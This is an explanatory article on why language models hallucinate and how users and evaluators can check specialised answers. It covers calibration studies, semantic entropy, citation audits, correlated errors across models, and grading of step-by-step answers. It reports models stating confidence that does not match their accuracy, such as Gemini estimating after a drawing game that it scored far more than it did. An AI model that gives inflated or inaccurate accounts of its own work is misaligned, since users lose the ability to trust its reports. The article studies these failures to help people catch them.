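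Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features responded this way to all four kinds of name. The "unknown" feature was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

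The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed it, the model declined far fewer than usual. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it declined to discuss without the change.

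Removing the feature is a more convincing test than strengthening it, because strengthening required adding a signal about twice the normal size of the model's internal state, which could disturb the model in other ways. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, the features came from the model before it was trained as an assistant. Pretraining therefore seems to produce features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training can connect them to "I don't know".

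### How a half-familiar name can lead to an invention

Researchers later traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. When a user asks this model a question, "can't answer" features become active by default, and features for familiar names and topics then suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologises. Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

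A model can make an error when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the features for known names and answers, which held back the refusal. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper by Karpathy too.

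They also tested the mechanism on the questions about sport. Activating the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The mechanism is therefore probably only part of the explanation. The Karpathy error is also a single example.

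If the account is right, a fairly well-known name such as "jade lizard" could be riskier than an obscure one. The name may have appeared in training often enough to suppress a refusal, even if the model never learned the condition on the credit. Nobody appears to have tested this on options strategies.

Newer work supports the idea that the signal comes in degrees. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one component of a model separated common names from obscure real ones with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect. However, intervening on the signal did not control hallucination, so researchers cannot always change the answer by using a signal they can read. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets the signal as a measure of familiarity, not truth. A model can be very familiar with a subject and still repeat a popular mistake about it.

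Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts errors directly, and found one in an earlier small Gemma model. On questions the model did not decline, the feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that a fire's cause was still under investigation.

### When a model contains the right answer but gives a wrong one

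A model can also carry traces of the right answer while it gives a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, the set of factual questions with many rare subjects. For questions where a model ranked another token above the first token of the right answer, they checked whether the right token scored higher than up to eight decoys in the model's middle layers. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about one person's birthplace.

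The right answer passed this test in 23% to 42% of the failures with one decoding method, 33% to 43% with another and 27% to 31% with a third. Some of these passes were luck, because a random choice among nine candidates succeeds 11% of the time. With a control trained on random labels, the right answer passed in 10% to 15% of the failures. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so it is hard to say exactly how many errors are of this kind.

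Ruscio and Thompson then raised the right token's final support to the level typical of the model's successful answers. The right token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of all the failures, including those where no method had found it in the middle layers. But the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38% of cases. A first token such as "San" can begin "San Diego" or "San Antonio", and the edit did not affect the tokens after it. The edit also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it cannot correct errors in practice.

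For some questions, a model succeeded with one prompt format and failed with another. When the researchers copied its internal state from the successful run into the failing one, the model's top prediction was the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a different question did so in at most 12%. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues could recover many right answers by rewording a question.

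Ruscio and Thompson caution against treating a decodable answer as a belief. A decodable answer is also not a signal that the answer the model chose is wrong. Their paper corrects an earlier version in which a processing mistake distorted several numbers and one conclusion. It covers one set of questions and no model above 14 billion parameters, so the shares may differ in today's leading models.

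### What happens when someone asks how sure the model is

Readers cannot inspect a model's internal features, so they depend on what it writes. Sadi and colleagues found that models' unprompted hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance. A user can also ask for a confidence figure, but the reply may not reflect the internal signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about.

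*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. A model's internal state can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. One direction in that space corresponded to the chance that the answer was right, and another to the confidence the model stated. The internal estimate was well calibrated, but the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate made the stated confidence much better calibrated, so the information was available but the model was hardly using it.

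*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in 11 models from several companies, using a preregistered analysis plan. The questions covered science, reading, logic and other subjects. In one test, a model had to predict the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and estimate the chance that its prediction was within a set margin, which ranged from 1 to 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chances from US life tables.

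| Questions and models | Average stated confidence | Average chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| All question sets, all models | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Age at death, other models | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| Age at death within 1 year, all models | 34.2% | 9.6% |

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists also find in people. Any noisy estimate of confidence will show this pattern to some degree. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, confidence must end up too high on the hardest ones. This makes stated confidence least reliable on difficult specialised questions, where readers most need it. The reasoning models did well on average in the age test, but all 11 models are now old.

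Somewhat newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches whether they are right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. They scored the models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A program that picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the random program. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%.

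The Brier score measures knowledge as well as calibration, so the ranking doesn't show calibration alone. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, while one that is always right and always certain scores zero. The five models that scored worse than the random program still clearly failed, because they could have done better by guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

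Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models usually stated about 25% confidence on these, although they guessed right more often than that. They could lower their confidence when a question was obviously unanswerable, but may find this harder when an obscure question looks like an ordinary one.

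Asking a model to estimate its score after a task, rather than before, does not necessarily help. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people and chatbots did both for several tasks. In a drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified about 14. People tended to lower their estimates after a poor result. The chatbots in this study are also old, and the other evidence suggests that better ones now exist.

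Training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to whether it is right. Damani and colleagues did this by including calibration in the reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after its calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence. Its analysis suggests that the training made better use of a signal the pretrained model already had. When a wrong answer comes with low confidence, the reader has a reason to check it.

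### What token probabilities leave out

A developer can read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer instead of asking it to state its confidence as a number. This avoids any problem with how the model puts its confidence into words. But companies often do not provide these probabilities for their commercial models, and OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed that post-training can make the probabilities less well calibrated.

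Token probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence naming a village's first postmaster. It gives the name, a single token, a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine tokens 0.95. The geometric mean, a common way to average token probabilities, is about 0.71. That looks fairly reassuring, although the name, the only token that matters to the reader, was little better than a guess. *HaluNet* (2025) notes that uncertainty may affect only a few tokens in this way, and that a model can also give a high probability to an answer with no factual support. It therefore combines token probabilities with the model's internal states.

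A low probability can be equally misleading. A model may put nearly all its probability on one date but split it among "1874", "in 1874" and "it opened in 1874". Each wording then looks uncertain, even though all three give the same date.

### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about meanings instead of wordings. A program asks the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers that mean the same thing. To decide whether two answers belong together, it can use a language model to check whether each implies the other. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the version based on simple counts:

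H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, suppose a program asks ten times when a small bridge opened, and the answers fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 1878 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1881 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
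| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.03 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats. It would be zero if all ten answers gave the same year, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten gave different years. The developer chooses a threshold above which the program flags or withholds the answer. Kalai and colleagues used a simpler form of the same idea when they compared two answers.

The score measures only how much the answers disagree, not whether 1874 or either of the other two years is right. A question with many correct answers can also score highly. If a user asks a model ten times to name a Nobel laureate and gets ten different correct names, the entropy is 2.30.

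Grouping the answers is difficult too, since "around 1875" might or might not count as agreeing with "1874". Li and Du point out that the result can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. In their method, an answer can belong partly to several groups, and a setting controls how much rare meanings count. They report that it gives more stable results than earlier methods, especially with few samples, but they studied only short answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers in different languages by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. The researchers had to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same.

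### When the model repeats its mistake

If all ten answers give the same wrong year, the semantic entropy is zero, just as if they were all right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its sampled answers agreed. Sampling shows how likely the model is to give an answer, which is different from how likely that answer is to be true.

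Some of this agreement is chance. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of tests. More samples would expose some of these cases, but not a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Lower temperatures make the problem worse because they make output less varied. *HACK* (2025) found more of these high-certainty hallucinations in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

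Agreement among a model's answers doesn't prove that they are correct, even when the model has the right information. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied hallucinations on questions whose answers the models knew, and 10% to 40% of those hallucinations were above the threshold for high certainty. Rewording the question may reveal some of these mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that many errors persist through every rewording.

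Many guides describe the jade lizard as having no upside risk, so ten runs of the same model might all repeat this false claim. The program would then report no uncertainty about a claim that costs the trader money.

### Confidence in each step

A confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, therefore tried to score each step. They used three open models and questions that require several linked facts, and had GPT-4o judge which steps were wrong.

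One simple method is to ask the model whether a step is true and take the probability it gives to "true" as its confidence. The paper's own method, GIBS, samples 20 solutions to each question and trains a separate small network to recognise the steps that recur in solutions with the right final answer. It gives low confidence to steps that depart from them. The table shows how well each signal distinguished the first wrong step in a chain from correct steps, measured by AUROC.

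| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the step is true | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| Spread of token probabilities | 0.557 | 0.600 | 0.684 |
| GIBS | 0.616 | 0.789 | 0.684 |

Asking the models was barely better than chance. GIBS was clearly better for DeepSeek, but for Phi-4-reasoning it tied with the spread of token probabilities. When people checked 50 wrong solutions from each of these two models, the step with the lowest GIBS score was the error in 40 of DeepSeek's solutions and 30 of Phi-4-reasoning's.

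In one example, the model had to find the palindromic number closest to the year in which the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The publisher is a university founded in 1886, so the answer is 1881, but the model started from 1977, the year the magazine began. It still failed when the researchers told it only that its final answer was wrong, but it found the right answer after they also showed it which early steps had low scores.

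Training GIBS requires answers known to be right, which are scarce in specialised fields. Liu and colleagues also tried treating the majority answer as the right one. On a test of all steps, this worked nearly as well for DeepSeek and Phi-4-reasoning but much worse for Llama, whose majority answers were often wrong. Like semantic entropy, this version can fail when answers share the same mistake.

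### Models respond to doubt but rarely express it

Some systems have a model write down its confidence after every step, so that it can go back when the number falls. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether the number falls when a step is wrong. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Theron kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Claude agreed with a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

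At the first wrong step, average stated confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so these drops were not a reliable warning. For every model, a step's position in the chain was a better predictor of whether the solution had gone wrong than stated confidence was, because later steps have had more chances to follow an error.

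The models also failed to account for uncertainty accumulating across steps. Ten steps at 95% confidence each should give about 60% confidence in the whole solution, but the models' stated confidence in it stayed almost the same as their confidence in the latest step.

Theron then cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the confidence marks with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. The same test on correct solutions showed the effect of mistaken doubt. The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer.

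| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Correct step, marked 95% | Correct step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

When a step was marked with low confidence, every model corrected more errors but also spoiled solutions that had been correct so far. For Llama, a mark of 10% added 10.2 points after a wrong step and subtracted 13.0 points after a correct one. Marking steps as doubtful therefore helps Llama only if at least 56% of the marked steps are wrong. The threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

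A prompt telling the models to re-examine their work when confidence fell below 50% raised the correction rate to 38.5% for Phi-4 and 38.0% for Qwen, but only to 9.4% for Mistral. It also made them reconsider many sound steps. So the models could act on doubt from outside, but their own confidence figures almost never indicated any.

These models are small, and their developers did not train them for the long reasoning and backtracking that current reasoning models use. The experiment also measured only the confidence the models wrote down. In 231 of the 2,017 chains with an error, the model still reached the right answer, so high stated confidence at a wrong step does not mean that the final answer will be wrong.

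## How can a user check an answer outside their own expertise?

People who can't judge an answer as a whole can often check parts of it. The steps below run roughly from least to most effort, so a reader can reject a bad answer early. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the answer into facts, rules with conditions, calculations and judgements | Tested only as part of a software tool |
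| 2. Ask whether an unfamiliar term exists before asking what it means | Tested on models, using invented terms |
| 3. Open the primary source for each fact the conclusion rests on | Tests show that citations often fail; the benefit of opening them follows from that |
| 4. Recompute the numbers and try extreme values | Follows from how the errors arise |
| 5. Ask what condition each rule needs | Tested on models that check reasoning, not on people |
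| 6. Ask again in a fresh conversation or another model, without showing the first answer | Related tests give modest and mixed results |
| 7. Take what remains to an expert | Follows from how the errors arise |

### Splitting the answer and checking its terms

In the constructed answer about the jade lizard, the break-even price is a calculation, "no upside risk" is a rule with a condition, and the advice to do nothing in a rally is a judgement that depends on the rule. Splitting the answer into these parts shows which ones the conclusion depends on, and those are the ones to check first.

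*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking reasoning traces. It links each step to the earlier steps it depends on, searches the web for the factual claims, and tests the inferences with a logic solver. In one example, a model calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It correctly subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get 33, but Hubble launched in 1990, so someone who only redid the subtraction would miss the error. In interviews, the 16 people who tried the tool said it was helpful, but this is weaker evidence than a count of the errors people catch.

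A user can check an unfamiliar term by asking a neutral question, such as "Is there an options strategy called a jade lizard?" In PhantomBench, models accepted invented terms more readily when asked what the terms meant. A "no" is more informative than a "yes". In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that models were more likely to decline to answer questions about wholly invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones, so a model may correctly confirm that something exists and then invent the details.

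If a register or catalogue exists, checking an answer against it is better than asking a model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with prompts about software packages that do not exist. For npm, the main JavaScript registry, the models went along with the false package on 94% of prompts, and the largest models did so on 87%. Asking a second model may not help, because different models can invent the same names. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model.

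### What web search fixes

Search greatly reduces made-up references but does less to ensure that a real reference supports the claim. Fan and colleagues asked models for cited answers to hard questions, then checked whether the references were real and supported the claims. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the share with unsupported content from 84% to 30%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, faulty references fell from 28% to 6% and unsupported content from 74% to 52%. On legal questions, search did not reduce GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate.

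Several other teams have compared claims with the pages cited for them. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports for *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). Three audits examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. Oumi, an AI startup, used the short factual questions of SimpleQA. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used general searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used about 3,600 health questions.

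| Study | System | Claims supported by the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, research questions | 70% and 48% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Leading commercial models of early 2026 | 39–77% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, short factual questions | 67% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | AI Overviews, general searches | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions, September 2026 | 57% |

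The figures differ partly because the questions differed and partly because some checks were stricter. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so they may have counted some claims as unsupported that the citation wasn't intended to cover. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google had linked to, so support elsewhere on a page didn't count. Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's software, found it stricter than human readers, and corrected their estimate upwards from 47%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Even the most favourable study found that about one claim in nine lacked support.

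Longer research can make a model's citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic, so a user who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

### Why the source has to be a primary one

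A list of links is poor evidence that an answer is right, and an unsupported claim can be true. Oumi found that 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. In the health audit, which graded answers against criteria written by physicians, an overview's accuracy had no relation to how well its sources supported it. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations.

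A claim can also be false even when a source supports it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, describes a journalist who wrote a blog post about winning a fictional hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's overview named him the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986, and a Jamaican newspaper reported the opening the next day. Of the overview's three sources, one had no date, one was vague, and one gave both 1986 and 1987.

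A primary source is the document that settles the matter or the closest record of it, such as the text of a law, a court's judgment, a company's dividend notice or a drug's official label. The reader should find the sentence that supports the claim and check that it covers the right place, date and kind of case. Search results don't show what an answer leaves out. In the health audit, 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements.

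If the source is too technical, a model can help compare it with the claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) studied how models describe earlier papers on a research question. When the researchers supplied the papers, the models made 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question, and independent checks found 26 of them wrong. The models' own checks then rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and 3 of the 12 right ones. That left 14 claims, of which 64% were right, compared with 32% before the check. The sample is small, but it suggests that such a check is worth doing but not enough by itself.

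### Testing the numbers and the rules

A user can catch arithmetic slips with a calculator and can expose a wrong method by trying extreme values. For example, an answer might say that to find a price before a 20% sales tax, you subtract 20% from the total. For a total of $120, this gives $96, which looks plausible, but the correct price is $100. With a 100% tax, a $50 item would cost $100, but subtracting 100% from that total gives an original price of zero, so the method must be wrong. Trying a stock price of $120 exposes the error about the jade lizard in the same way.

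For longer calculations, an assistant can write and run code, but code that runs without an error message can still be wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* classified 2,542 hallucinations in answers about programming. Nearly half would have failed when someone installed, imported or compiled the code. Another 43% would have run normally, and a false claim would have been the only sign of the error. It therefore helps to test the code on a case with a known answer.

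To check a rule, a user can ask the model under what conditions it holds. Asking "Is it true that a jade lizard has no upside risk?" tends to prompt a yes. A better question is "Under what conditions does a jade lizard have no upside risk?", because it asks for the part that the constructed answer left out. In the study by Park and colleagues, prompts about omissions helped models find them but also caused more false alarms. A user should therefore look up the conditions a model lists, since some will turn out to be irrelevant.

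### Asking again somewhere else

One reason to check an answer in a new conversation is that mistakes can carry over within the old one. In tests by Fan and colleagues, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites another reason, Tsui's finding that models fail to correct errors in their own output but do correct the same errors when they appear to come from elsewhere.

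The measured benefit of a fresh conversation is small, however. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's reviews in a new session were not significantly better than its reviews in the original one. Two Claude reviews in new sessions together found 43% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57%, but that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found. The improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

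A reviewer can find many faults without making the answers more accurate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected the most errors, but they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

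In these experiments, the reviewers saw the work they were judging. A user can instead ask the original question again without showing the first answer, so that it can't sway the second, though nobody seems to have tested how much this helps ordinary users. It helps most clearly when the two answers conflict, because at least one must be wrong and the user knows what to look up.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

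Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for wrong answers picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

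Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to another company's model may help so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The more accurate model is probably the better choice for a second opinion, whichever company made it. Using one method of reading judgements from models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both then accept about 10% of them at the higher correlation and about 8% at the lower one, while halving both error rates at the higher correlation reduces this to about 4%. In the study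 itself, the same method showed both models accepting 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. Another method gave 8.4% and 8.9%, so the small advantage of using different families disappeared.

Asking several models also has limits, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items but provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, although a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. Asking one model the same question repeatedly can be even less reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested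 GPT-4.1, now an old model, on hard science questions. When it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports almost no shared errors on competition mathematics, where wrong answers vary widely, but a shared-error rate of about 14% on a test with ten answer options. "What is the profit per share if the stock finishes at 120?" is therefore a better question for a second model than "Is the upside safe?", because two models are less likely to agree on a wrong number by chance.

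For a yes-or-no claim, a user can test the opposite statement in a separate conversation. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues used this test on pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". After they corrected for a bias towards "yes", it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model had consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

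### How much is a check worth?

Suppose 70% of answers of some kind are right, and a check passes 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 right ones and 120 wrong ones pass. The chance that an answer is right after passing is

665 / (665 + 120) ≈ 85%

If the answer fails the check, the chance that it is right drops to 35/215, or about 16%. If it passes, and then passes a second check with the same pass rates and independent errors, the chance rises from 85% to about 93%. But if the second check passes exactly the same answers as the first, the chance stays at 85%. A calculation or a primary source therefore usually adds more than another model's agreement.

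Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how much an error would cost. If an error has a 20% chance of occurring and would cost $200, the expected loss is $40. A check that catches 90% of errors saves $36 on average, so it is worth up to that much in fees and time. This assumes that catching the error avoids the whole loss and that false alarms cost nothing. If the error would cost $2,000, as with ten jade lizards in a rally, the same check is worth up to $360, which could justify paying an expert for half an hour.

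An expert can help more in the same amount of time if the reader brings a specific question. The trader could show her broker the strikes, premiums and payoff table and ask what could go wrong before expiry. That question covers the dividend, which she would not have known to mention.

### Do warnings and better designs help?

Little evidence supports general warnings so far. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils solved equations with help from a cartoon fox. Some saw a message that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only a request to read its messages carefully.

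The warned pupils asked for more hints than unwarned pupils, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but their error rates and the time they took did not differ significantly. All the hints were correct, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps people notice mistakes. The extra hints also came from the fox itself, so asking for them was not an independent check.

Changes to the answers themselves look somewhat more promising. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two designs with people learning a technical subject. Learners with a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors involving faulty logic, but they did not consult other resources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. However, a warning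 on every answer cannot show a learner which ones need checking. The researchers suggest making such signals more credible.

Users can ask for a short answer with the facts, assumptions and calculation on separate lines. The results on shorter answers make this worth trying, although the study tested a chatbot designed to answer that way, not one asked to by users.

### When to use the answer and when to leave it

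An answer is ready to use when primary sources confirm the facts behind its conclusion, its calculations are correct, and the conditions for applying the rules it relies on are met. A lower standard is enough if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with a recipe or a first draft of some code.

If the terms and documents are real but the conclusion depends on a condition or judgement the reader can't check, the answer is useful only as a list of things to look up. The jade lizard answer would give the trader the strategy's name and the terms "short put" and "call spread", which she can use to find guides that state the condition on the credit. She should ignore its advice about ten positions until she has calculated the loss in a rally.

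A reader should stop relying on an answer if a fact it depends on has no source, or if a serious and irreversible decision rests on a point that no document or expert has settled. For example, the tenant whose assistant invented a 60-day limit for her appeal should not plan around 2 May if she can't find that limit in the law or on the ruling. She should contact the court or a lawyer straight away, because the real deadline may be earlier.

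## How should evaluators grade specialised and multi-step answers?

A user checks one answer at a time, but someone choosing between models has to grade many answers consistently. In outcome grading, the evaluator compares only the final answer with a key. In process grading, the evaluator scores each step that leads to it.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a test question gives the strikes and premiums of the trader's jade lizard and asks how much she loses per share if the stock finishes at 120. The right answer is $2, which is the $5 width of the call spread minus the $3 credit. A model might write:

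1. The width is 110 − 105 = 4.
2. The credit is 2.00 + 1.50 − 0.50 = 2.00.
3. The loss is 4 − 2 = 2.

The width and the credit are each a dollar too low, so the mistakes cancel and the final answer is right. An evaluator who checks only that answer gives full marks and misses both errors, which are visible in the steps. The errors matter because a trader who reused the $2 credit would put her downside break-even at 93 instead of 92.

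Outcome grading can also be too harsh. A model that finds the correct width and credit but writes 5 − 3 = 1 scores zero, the same as a model that claims a rally can't cause a loss.

How often right answers rest on wrong steps depends on the subject. In competition mathematics, up to half of models' right answers rested on faulty steps, according to research cited in *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a test of engineering problems since updated with 2026 models. But in *ENGTRACE*'s own study of 300 engineering solutions, whether the final answer was right predicted experts' verdicts on the reasoning almost perfectly (AUROC 0.974). Of the 178 wrong steps the experts found in solutions with right answers, 175 were slips in calculation. Grading only the final answer is therefore a reasonable shortcut for problems like these, unless readers will reuse the intermediate figures.

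Process grading also has problems. It takes longer, and a grader who follows a model solution closely may mark down a valid shortcut. If an answer omits a condition, there may be no wrong step to mark. Graders also need a rule for steps that apply correct arithmetic to wrong figures, such as 4 − 2 = 2. In many tests, graders identify only the first error so that one mistake does not count several times.

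### Tests for finding the first error

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, set the pattern for these tests. People marked the first wrong step in models' written solutions to mathematics problems. A program or model under test has to name that step or report that there is no error. If it passes a share a of the sound solutions and names the right step in a share b of the faulty ones, its score is

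2ab / (a + b)

This average, called the harmonic mean, is closer to the lower of the two figures. A program that passes every solution scores zero, and so does one that rejects every solution. On one part of ProcessBench, an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, passed 98% of sound solutions but located only 46% of the errors. It scored 63%, whereas an ordinary average would have been 72%.

Later tests have extended the idea to long reasoning traces (DeltaBench, 2025), medicine (MedPRMBench, 2026) and the logs of AI agents. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often insert an error into a correct solution instead. They then know exactly where the error is, but inserting it can leave clues that have nothing to do with the error itself.

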